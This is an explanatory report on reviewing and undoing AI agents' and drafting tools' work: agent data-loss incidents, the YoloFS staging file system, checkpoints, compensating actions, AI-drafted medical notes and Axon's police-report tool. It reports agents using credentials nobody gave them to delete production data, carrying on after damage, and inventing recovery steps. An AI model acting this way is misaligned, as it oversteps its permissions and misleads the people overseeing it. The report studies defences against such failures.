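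Each of them has a point. Crane left a powerful token where the agent could find it and apparently had no recent copy of his data outside Railway. Cursor's agent went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which would have been overreach even if the volume had been the right one. Without the log, it is impossible to judge how much of that was due to the model and how much to Cursor's software. But Railway was best placed to prevent the loss, because it had already built the delay and a customer had run into the gap less than two weeks earlier.

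Fewer parties could be blamed in the Replit case because one company supplied the agent, the database and the rollback. Masad accepted responsibility for the deletion. SaaStr, in its account, asks "Our fault?" about the shared database, and The Stack thought Lemkin should have read the documentation. It was reasonable to expect him to look up how recovery works, but less reasonable to expect him to guess that his test and live data shared a database.

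A 48-hour delay on API deletions, including deletions of backups, would have saved PocketOS's data. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning or how broad the token's permissions were. His service might still have gone down briefly.

Replit already had a working undo, so the most useful single addition there was a separate production database that the agent could not change. Separation was not enough at PocketOS, where the agent got out of its test environment with a token it found in a file.

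## YoloFS: undo built into the file system

PocketOS and Jason Lemkin recovered their databases because a hosting company had kept a copy. When an agent deletes files on someone's own computer, there may be no other copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026, describes a research system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The name comes from "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for running an agent with approval turned off.

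### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

The researchers first collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report faults in software. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

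Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. In the first two groups, agents overwrote files in 44 percent of cases, deleted them in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and erased the user's home folder, because `~` is also shorthand for that folder.

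Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 percent ended in permanent loss, 31 percent were easy to repair, and 29 percent took substantial work to repair. In 68 percent of the cases where the report records how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11 percent, it gave false information, such as invented recovery steps.

These percentages describe only what people report. Someone who loses years of documents is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file in a minute, so 40 percent is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general. The reports also leave out damage that nobody has noticed.

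The researchers assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one per report. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and user review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, there was a prompt, but it lacked the information the user needed to judge the action.

### What a build command can hide

The paper's example is `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in the Rust language and runs scripts that come with any outside packages the program uses. If an attacker has tampered with a package, its script can read the user's SSH key, a file that lets them log in to other computers, and change the settings that load whenever they open a terminal. The user sees only a request to run `cargo build`, so even someone with no approval fatigue would have no reason to refuse.

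Rules that filter commands have the same weakness. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a Python script that calls `os.remove`. Wu and colleagues dealt with hidden effects by trying each command in a container first. YoloFS instead lets the command run on what looks like the user's own disk and intercepts its reads and writes.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

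Each of the agent's commands can reach files only through YoloFS, whether the command is a shell instruction, a Python script or a compiled program.

YoloFS stages every change. When a command first modifies an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and modifies the copy. It keeps a map in which each changed path points to a staged copy, to a file on the real disk, or to nothing. It also records each change in a journal, along with what the path pointed to before. The agent works with the map's version of the disk while the real files stay unchanged. At the end, the user reviews the changes and can commit them, abort the session or leave everything staged, but the agent can't commit or abort.

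The journal also provides snapshots. After each command, YoloFS marks its place in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier mark. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, so the agent can restore them if returning was a mistake.

Undo is no help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS also uses rules to control access. Each rule applies to a path and everything below it, unless a more specific rule overrides it. A rule can allow access, refuse it, allow only reading, or require the user's approval for all access or only for writing. When a command needs approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. The user can apply their answer once or save it as a rule, and YoloFS refuses access if nobody answers in time. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see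 a request to read their SSH key, which is much easier to judge than the build command.

One of the researchers' test tasks shows what happens to a mistaken deletion. An agent runs a code formatter, which should only tidy the layout of the code but also deletes two documentation files. For each of these files:

1. The formatter asks the operating system to delete the file. YoloFS makes the path point to nothing and records the deletion in its journal. The real file stays on the disk, although the agent can no longer see it.
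2. When the formatter finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the file as deleted.
3. If the agent decides that a formatter shouldn't delete documentation, it returns to the previous snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the earlier map from the journal, and the file reappears.
4. If the agent accepts the deletion, it shows up in the user's final review. Aborting the session brings the file back, but also discards all the agent's other staged changes.
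5. If the user commits, YoloFS deletes the real file, and recovery then depends on backups.

Git offers less protection than YoloFS. It tracks only selected files inside a project and often skips those that hold passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

### What the tests found

The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. In some, the agent could have read the script beforehand, while in others the damage came from a compiled program without its source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8, without being told to look for it. When a command meant to check code for errors deleted two files, Claude Code remarked that this "seems unusual for a linting tool".

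In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. Whether the agent missed the damage depended on whether it looked like something the command might be expected to do. Hiding the cause better didn't make the agent more likely to miss it. The agent missed the damage in one of the three tasks with a single readable script and in one of the three with a compiled program.

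YoloFS staged the changes in these three tasks, so the real files were safe until a commit. But no person reviewed the changes in the test. A user might think it normal for a deployment script to delete a folder, and people reviewing Magentic-UI's work often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable.

A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

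| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Nearly all of YoloFS's advantage over plain Claude Code comes from work inside the project, where staging makes prompts unnecessary. Codex interrupted users as rarely as YoloFS did because it runs commands in a restricted environment, but it changes project files directly. The count of interruptions includes only moments when the agent has to wait for the user, so it leaves out the review before committing. YoloFS replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and the test doesn't show how well people make that decision.

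The tests leave out other conditions that would matter in daily use. The projects in the first test had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a list of changed files was short and a wrong deletion stood out. A real build can change thousands of files. A script answered every permission request with "allow". The researchers ran YoloFS only with Claude Code, using one model, and compared it with ordinary permission prompts rather than the automated review that Anthropic has since made the default. They also left conflicts between sessions to other systems. Committing replaces the real file with the staged version, so it could overwrite an edit the user made in the meantime.

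### Checkpoints in current products

Several coding agents already let users return to an earlier state, but they cover less than YoloFS does. Anthropic builds checkpoints into Claude Code. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains its rollback feature, which Lemkin's agent wrongly said could not restore his database. In *Never lose your way*, Vogel and Kiuna describe a similar feature in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes the one in Hermes, an agent that runs on the user's computer or a server.

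| | When it saves | What it saves | What it misses | The user's later edits on restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | Changes by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents), linked files | Lost if they are in a file the agent also edited |
| Replit | When the agent reaches a milestone | Project files, settings, conversation and database | The live database, which has a separate restore | Removed, though users can move forward to a later checkpoint |
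| Kiro | Before each task | Files the agent changed in this session | Everything else | Lost if they are in a file the agent also edited |
| Hermes | Before file edits and certain destructive commands, if switched on | Files in the project folder | Files over 10 MB, work in containers, separate Git projects inside the folder | Kept by default |

Claude Code's gap is the most serious of these, because agents often delete files with shell commands. If the agent runs `rm` on a file it never edited, the rewind menu can't restore the file. Anthropic says that checkpoints don't replace version control. Claude Code keeps the last 100 checkpoints in a session and deletes the saved files after about 30 days.

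A Replit rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user ticks a box, and even then it restores only the development copy. This default is sensible because the data may have changed for good reasons since the checkpoint. But someone trying to undo damage to the database could restore the code, see the old version of the application and wrongly assume that the data had been restored too.

The products differ most in how they treat the user's own work. In the file-recovery tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the whole saved file erased later edits, while a merge could keep them. They also tried a cautious method that restored a file only if nobody had touched it since the agent's edit. If someone had, the method kept the later work but also left the agent's mistake in place.

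Kiro restores the whole file, and Claude Code's documentation implies that it does too. Hermes is closer to the cautious method. It records what it last wrote to each file, skips any file that no longer matches, and lists the skipped files for the user to deal with. None of the four products' guides describes a merge.

Hermes's caution can make a restore incomplete. It records only changes made with its own editing tools, so a file changed by one of its shell commands could look like the user's work, and an ordinary restore might skip it. The `--all` option restores such files but also overwrites the user's edits. Hermes takes a snapshot before restoring, so a bad restore can be undone. Nous Research now leaves checkpoints off by default, partly because they take up space and "most users never use" them. Users who haven't turned them on before something goes wrong will have no checkpoint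 to restore.

### A refund across four systems

None of these tools can undo an effect outside the files or databases they save. YoloFS would not have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, because that request changed nothing on the local disk. YoloFS can block a program from reading a password, but it can't undo the disclosure once the password has reached someone else. In the researchers' tests, work inside the project needed no permission, so a program could have read a password stored there unless the user had added a rule against it.

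For actions in outside services, the usual remedy is a compensating action. Suppose an agent at an online shop refunds £60 for a returned jacket, then someone discovers that it used the wrong customer's order. By then it has changed four systems:

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Had the payment provider return £60 | Charge the customer £60 again | Two entries on the customer's bank statement |
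| Marked the order as refunded | Change the status back | Anything another system did in response |
| Added a credit note to the accounts | Add an entry that cancels it | Both entries in the ledger |
| Emailed the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

*Building Transactional Workflows Across Non-Transactional APIs* makes the point about the bank statement. The second payment repairs the balance without removing the first.

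Each compensating action can also fail. The customer's card may have expired, or the shop may need their agreement to charge it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, note that compensation depends on permissions and on the other steps. For example, the shop shouldn't reset the order while a warehouse is still acting on the refund. People outside the system may have acted too. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of a supplier who responds to an offer before the agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has done.

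### When the agent can't tell whether it acted

Compensation depends on the agent knowing what happened. Suppose the shop's agent asks for the refund and the connection drops before the provider answers. The agent can't tell whether the money moved. Trofimov and Novikov describe three responses, each of which can go wrong. If the agent tries again, the customer may get £120. If it assumes success, the customer may get nothing. If it tries to reverse the refund, it may charge the customer for money they never received.

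The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 business tasks by letting each action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. Agents that tried again duplicated the action in 512 of 960 trials, or 53 percent. Adding keys eliminated duplicates on the three services that checked them, but the other nine did not, so the overall rate fell only to 45 percent. Every trial produced a duplicate on five services that had no protection.

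The models in the main test were small and old, so the 53 percent figure is little evidence of how current agents would perform. But a better model can't make a service recognise a repeated request. The model could check whether the first request went through, if the service allows it. Zhu and colleagues warn that even then, a record missing during the check may appear a moment later.

Agents often have no reliable way to find out what protection a service offers. Trofimov and Novikov examined the labels on 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The standard labels can't fully express any of the properties needed to prevent these errors. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services should let an agent mark all its requests with one task number and later ask each service to reverse everything under that number.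 This would help with bookings and records, but not with an email that someone has read.

Checkpoints can make duplicates more likely. *Always-On Agents* lists repeated irreversible actions among the failures that follow a restart. If a user restores the conversation to a point before the refund, the agent has no record of paying it and may pay it again. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) adds that an agent tends to write a slightly different request the second time, which a service may not recognise as a repeat.

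### Waiting or asking first

Software can hold some actions back until the rest of the job has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings straight away because it can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. It queues the email and sends it only once all the bookings have gone through. In a test, the system blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 valid ones.

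This works only if someone has correctly labelled email as irreversible. It also protects against jobs that fail partway, but every step of the mistaken refund succeeded, on the wrong order. A fixed delay, like Railway's 48 hours for deleted volumes, could give the shop time to notice the mistake, but only if someone looks before the delay ends. It would also make customers wait longer for correct refunds.

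The alternative is to ask before acting. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act freely when it can restore the earlier state, and tell the user afterwards. If it can only compensate for the action, it should ask or stay within a budget approved in advance. If recovery would need outside help, it should ask every time, and it should never take an irreversible action without explicit permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate for.

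It is hard to know which kind of action it is. Waghmare and Sufi found that the answer varies even for closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor.

They also replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions different rules would have paused. Prompting the user before every change would have paused 18 of 29 harmful actions that attackers had induced. A second rule added a prompt before any action that could send data out once the agent had read some, and it would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have produced 1,904 prompts, only nine more than the first. All 11 additional harmful actions were paused because the rule counted web browsing as a possible way for data to leak. A pause only gives someone the chance to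 refuse, though, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't refuse.

Good undo could even make those decisions worse. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that when the reversible parts of a job become very easy to undo, agents and people treat the irreversible parts differently. A shop worker who can restore any file with one click may get used to approving first and checking later, which is the wrong habit for a request to send money.

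## Doctors who sign AI-drafted messages and notes

Doctors can correct an AI-drafted message or note after signing it, but by then the patient may have acted on bad advice, or a colleague may have relied on the note. Their review before signing is therefore the main safeguard.

### How a draft reaches the doctor

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch academic hospital introduced AI-drafted replies. One language model sorts each message that patients send through an online portal into a category, such as test results or medication. Another drafts a reply using the message, the standing instructions for that category, and selected details from the patient's record. The doctor sees the message and the draft, and chooses whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply.

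The hospital requires the doctor to review the draft before sending it. The software enforces an extra step before the draft goes out, but it can't detect whether the doctor has read the text.

Draft notes begin with a recording of the visit. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, which a language model condenses into a note. The doctor then reviews the note and approves it for the medical record. These tools, known as AI scribes, are spreading quickly. Doctors Manitoba, an association of doctors in the Canadian province, found that about 20 percent of doctors routinely used one, up from 6 percent two years earlier.

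Doctors can check a drafted reply against the patient's message on the screen, but they may have to check a note against their memory of the conversation, because some products automatically delete the recording. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but also removes evidence that could later show whether the note was wrong.

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One message described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five doctors caught this, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Of the other three drafts,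 one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Seven to nine sent each wrong draft unedited, which leaves four to eight who edited it but didn't properly fix the error. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 20 agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

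With so few participants, the miss rates are uncertain. If 15 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be from about 53 to 89 percent, and if 13 of 20 miss it, from about 43 to 82 percent. Even the lowest of these rates would be alarming for an error as dangerous as the one about the sick child.

The simulation can't show how often such errors reach real patients, because the researchers chose the messages and nobody's health depended on the answers. All the doctors worked from drafts, so it is unclear how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply, perhaps mistaking it for a stomach virus. The misspelled drug name is clearer evidence against the tool, because the mistake came from the draft.

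### Doctors ignore most drafts

In everyday use, doctors are much more selective. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York over about ten months. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80 percent of messages were never answered. The 19.4 percent probably refers only to messages that were answered. If so, about 4 percent of all drafts contributed to anything a patient received.

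At the Dutch hospital, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58 percent of them. But in more than half of those, they kept almost none of the draft's wording. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, overlapped substantially with the draft.

In the published example, a doctor changed the medical advice in the AI draft as well as its tone. A patient with a recent stomach infection had asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft suggested waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, but the doctor advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

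These figures are consistent with Biro's result. Doctors may discard a draft because it is long-winded or they prefer their own words, without having noticed an error. The drafts they keep are presumably the ones that seem plausible, as the advice about a stomach virus does. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the varied use and editing of drafts suggest safe use, but they measured wording and time, not whether the replies were correct.

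Drafts didn't save the Dutch clinicians time either. The median reply took 153 seconds when they kept a substantial part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. They wrote faster with a draft but spent longer reading before they began. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of replies may have differed in difficulty.

A much larger American study, of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, raises the same doubt. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing replies. This matters for safety too, because a doctor whose employer expects drafts to save time can most easily save it by reading less carefully.

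### What doctors change in draft notes

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to rate drafts from their own visits. The doctors rated 356 and reported these problems:

| Problem | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| The draft left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
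| The AI invented something that nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| The draft misattributed or wrongly included something from the visit | 9.3% |

Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 percent, contained an error that the doctors thought could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. The true rates may be higher, since the doctors could report only the errors they noticed.

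Doctors left 14.9 percent of the 960 notes with editing data exactly as the AI wrote them. They reported no problems in 68 percent of the drafts they rated, so leaving a note unedited doesn't prove that a doctor was careless.

When doctors do edit, they often change medical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures or orders featured in 40.0 percent of the passages, symptoms in 30.3 percent and medications in 27.3 percent. Only 7.2 percent involved tone or how certain a statement sounded. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

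The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Some described serious mix-ups. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it.

But clinicians also edited for reasons that had little to do with catching the AI's mistakes. Seventeen of the 30 mentioned keeping the record accurate, while 25 mentioned billing codes, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis later changed. Another said more detail in a note helps justify a higher charge for the visit.

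### Missing information and what an edit proves

Omissions are hard to spot because the rest of the draft can look correct. If a draft wrongly says that a patient has diabetes, a doctor who knows otherwise can delete the statement. But one of the drafts at Davis left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and to notice an omission like that, a doctor has to remember the conversation independently of the draft. O'Kane and colleagues say that simulation studies support this explanation. People reviewing Magentic-UI's work had a similar problem with recipes that the agent had never scrolled down to.

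O'Kane and colleagues also report that 44 percent of invented sentences could cause major harm, compared with 16.7 percent of omissions. But a doctor reviewing the draft may be more likely to miss a dangerous omission than a dangerous invented sentence.

Guo and colleagues recommend training doctors to check the riskiest details in a draft, such as drug names, doses and the certainty of a diagnosis. This should help doctors catch false statements, but it directs their attention to what is already in the draft. Writing down the main points of the visit before opening the draft might do more to help them notice omissions.

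An edit shows that the doctor looked at the words they changed, but it is weak evidence that they checked anything else. For each wrong draft in Biro's simulation, several doctors made edits but left the error in. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the final notes were correct, so even a change to a dose could have introduced a mistake. Axon's tool for drafting police reports can require edits, which has the same limitation. Planting errors for the reviewer to find tests attention more directly.

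Review can still prevent much harm. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

### Who is liable when a signed draft is wrong

In both the United States and Germany, a mistake in a signed note generally counts as malpractice only if the patient can prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The dispute is often about whether a reasonably careful doctor could have done the same. Medical boards, which license doctors, can also discipline them without a lawsuit.

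Regulators generally treat a signed draft as the doctor's own work. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024) emphasises human accountability in its guidance on AI. The North Carolina Medical Board's policy (2018, amended January 2026) makes doctors responsible for the accuracy of their notes, particularly when they use dictation software or AI. Doctors who follow an AI's treatment advice must be able to explain why, and those who depart from it should record their reasons. The board also says doctors may not blame a record system for failing to recommend a test.

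TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes*, advice from a Texas malpractice insurer, warns that signing without review could increase a doctor's liability. It also reports that the federation discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated text. If a doctor finds an error after signing, Texas rules require a dated correction that leaves the original legible. The record then shows the signed note and its corrections, but not necessarily what the AI first wrote.

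According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US law generally holds the doctor responsible for negligence, even when AI was involved. Hospitals may share the liability, depending on the facts, while software companies have limited exposure to it.

### What jurors make of an AI's finding

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that go to trial take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. The clearest results come from radiology, where an AI system may flag a scan as abnormal and leave a record of the flag.

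Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. A second experiment, with 282 participants, used a similar case, in which a drug given for a suspected stroke made the bleeding worse. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the design, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the exact counts.

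| Experiment | What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI was involved | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
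| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case, but participants were more likely to blame them when the AI had found it. When the AI missed it too, participants were slightly less likely to blame the radiologist than when no AI was used, although the six-point difference could be due to chance. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced blame more, perhaps because it reminded them that a scan can be hard to read.

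The second reading reduced the share who sided with the patient by 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. It didn't help the patient in the story, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times, but participants may reasonably have seen it as evidence of care. In a real case, the radiologist would need a record of the first reading to prove it happened.

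Tacconelli and colleagues found that agreement with an AI can also protect a doctor. Their participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. American adults rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
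|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German adults, the gain was 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard one. The researchers also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These doctors also rated rejecting an AI's standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it.

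These participants all read short scenarios, so the percentages don't predict verdicts in real trials. The consistent direction of the results is more informative, and it gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warns that this leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients.

It is less clear how jurors would treat a record of an AI's draft. If a draft told a patient to go to hospital and the doctor deleted that sentence, the record might count against the doctor as a correct AI flag on a scan would. If the draft contained the error and the doctor left it in, jurors might blame the doctor less because the software made the mistake first, or more because the doctor seemed not to have read the draft. The radiology experiments can't settle this because the AI in them gave a separate opinion and didn't write the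 radiologist's report.

### Blame without much control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Elish argues that a human operator can protect the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to handle an unfamiliar emergency.

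Doctors who use drafting tools are in a similar position in some ways. The Dutch clinicians couldn't see the instructions that shaped their drafts, and the hospital's agreement with its software supplier prevented the researchers from publishing them. Individual doctors may also have little say over which product they use or how many messages they must answer. A tool that is usually right may make them less watchful, as Biro and colleagues suggest happened in their simulation.

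The usual reply is that a signature would be worthless if doctors weren't responsible for what they signed. Patients trust a message from their doctor because a qualified person answers for it. If doctors could blame the software, they would have less reason to read the draft, and an injured patient might have nobody to hold to account. Doctors also have more control than the pilots did, since they can discard the draft and write their own reply, as most of the New York doctors did.

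This is a good argument for holding doctors responsible, but not for holding them solely responsible. Responsibility also doesn't guarantee careful checking, as Mosier and colleagues found with airline pilots.

It is fairer to hold doctors responsible for their notes when they control what the notes say. AB 1637, a California bill sponsored by a doctors' union, would make doctors responsible for their notes in every clinical setting, but would also limit who else could change them. In May, the Medical Board of California (2026) listed its position as support if legislators amended the bill. However, doctors who control the final text may still not have time to check it.

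How much blame a doctor deserves also depends on what they could have seen. The doctors who missed the signs of ketoacidosis could have seen them in the patient's message. A doctor who reviews a note hours after the visit, when the recording no longer exists, may have only their memory to check for omissions. If the hospital set that schedule and chose to delete the recording, it should share the blame for anything the doctor misses.

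## Axon Draft One: police reports drafted by AI

Police officers who use AI to draft reports can usually check the draft against a recording, which doctors reviewing AI-drafted notes may not have. Draft One, a tool from the police-equipment company Axon, drafts an incident report from an officer's body-camera audio. The officer then edits and signs it. Mistakes can be serious, because a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that these reports influence whether suspects stay in jail before trial and what plea bargains they make.

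### From the recording to the report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes each step. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. They select one or more recordings and enter the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest. They also choose a length of up to about 800 words.

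Before writing the draft, the software suggests details that may be missing from the transcript. The officer can type or dictate these and anything else they want to include. Axon tells officers to think of their additions as an informal memo "for your eyes only", which the software will polish and work into the narrative. An agency can also let officers create a draft from their own account, without a recording.

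Draft One works from the transcript, so it can't include what the video shows unless someone described it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they observe during an incident. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", that claim enters the transcript and may enter the draft, whether or not it was true.

The officer previews the draft and either discards it or inserts it into the report for editing. By default, it is in the first person, as if the officer had written it. The recording and transcript are available beside the text. But when an agency creates a new user role, people in that role can create drafts from transcripts without being able to play the recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, they can't check against the audio whether the software misheard someone.

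### What each safeguard makes an officer do

The City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, acknowledges that drafts can contain mistakes and presents officer review and sign-off as the remedy. Axon has built several features to get officers to review the drafts.

Draft One leaves a gap marked [INSERT] where the recording lacks a detail that the report needs. The officer has to find and remove every gap before submitting the report, but can delete one without supplying the missing detail. The software also marks only the omissions it detects. If traffic noise drowned out a witness, there may be no gap where that person's account should be.

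Agencies can also have the software plant obvious errors, such as Axon's example of a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. The errors appear after the officer inserts the draft, and the software blocks submission until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer looked at the text, but not that they compared it with the recording. An officer can spot a sentence about squirrels by skimming, but has to know who said what to notice that the draft attributes one brother's threat to the other. The dangerous drafts that most doctors missed in Biro's simulation also looked sensible.

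A plausible planted error, such as the wrong street name, would be a better test of attention. The software could record where it put the error and still block the report until the officer corrected it. But a plausible false detail could affect the officer's memory of the incident. A safer improvement would be to log how often each officer tries to submit a report with a squirrel still in it. Axon's list of audit entries does not include such attempts.

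Another setting requires officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words. The agency chooses whether the software blocks a report that falls short or only shows a warning. Deleting words, moving them and filling an [INSERT] gap all count as changes, but removing a planted error does not.

For a 400-word draft, the lowest threshold is 40 words. An officer could meet it by filling five gaps with eight words each, without checking any of the draft's claims. The most important correction might be adding the word "not", which changes the length by only a quarter of one percent. An officer with an accurate draft would still have to alter it, by 160 words at the highest threshold, which could introduce mistakes. This is probably the least useful of the safeguards, because it measures how much officers edit rather than whether they check the draft.

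Finally, the officer types their name under a statement. In the default version, they confirm that they reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it accurately represents their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The signature shows who answers for the report, and a lawyer can later question the officer about it. But typing a name takes a few seconds and doesn't prove that the officer read the report.

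The default statement also refers to the officer's recollection rather than the recording. Someone who reads a fluent draft soon after a confusing incident may start to remember the incident as the draft describes it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) considers this contamination of memory a problem the technology can't solve, even in theory.

Officers can also copy part of a draft without signing, in highlighted passages of up to 250 characters each. The software asks for a signature once they have copied half the draft. The log would still show that they had requested the draft.

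By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. This safeguard doesn't depend on the officer's attention, and it excludes many of the cases where an error could do the most harm. But agencies can remove both limits, and the software relies on what the officer enters, so an officer whose request is blocked can change the charge level and try again, although the audit trail records this.

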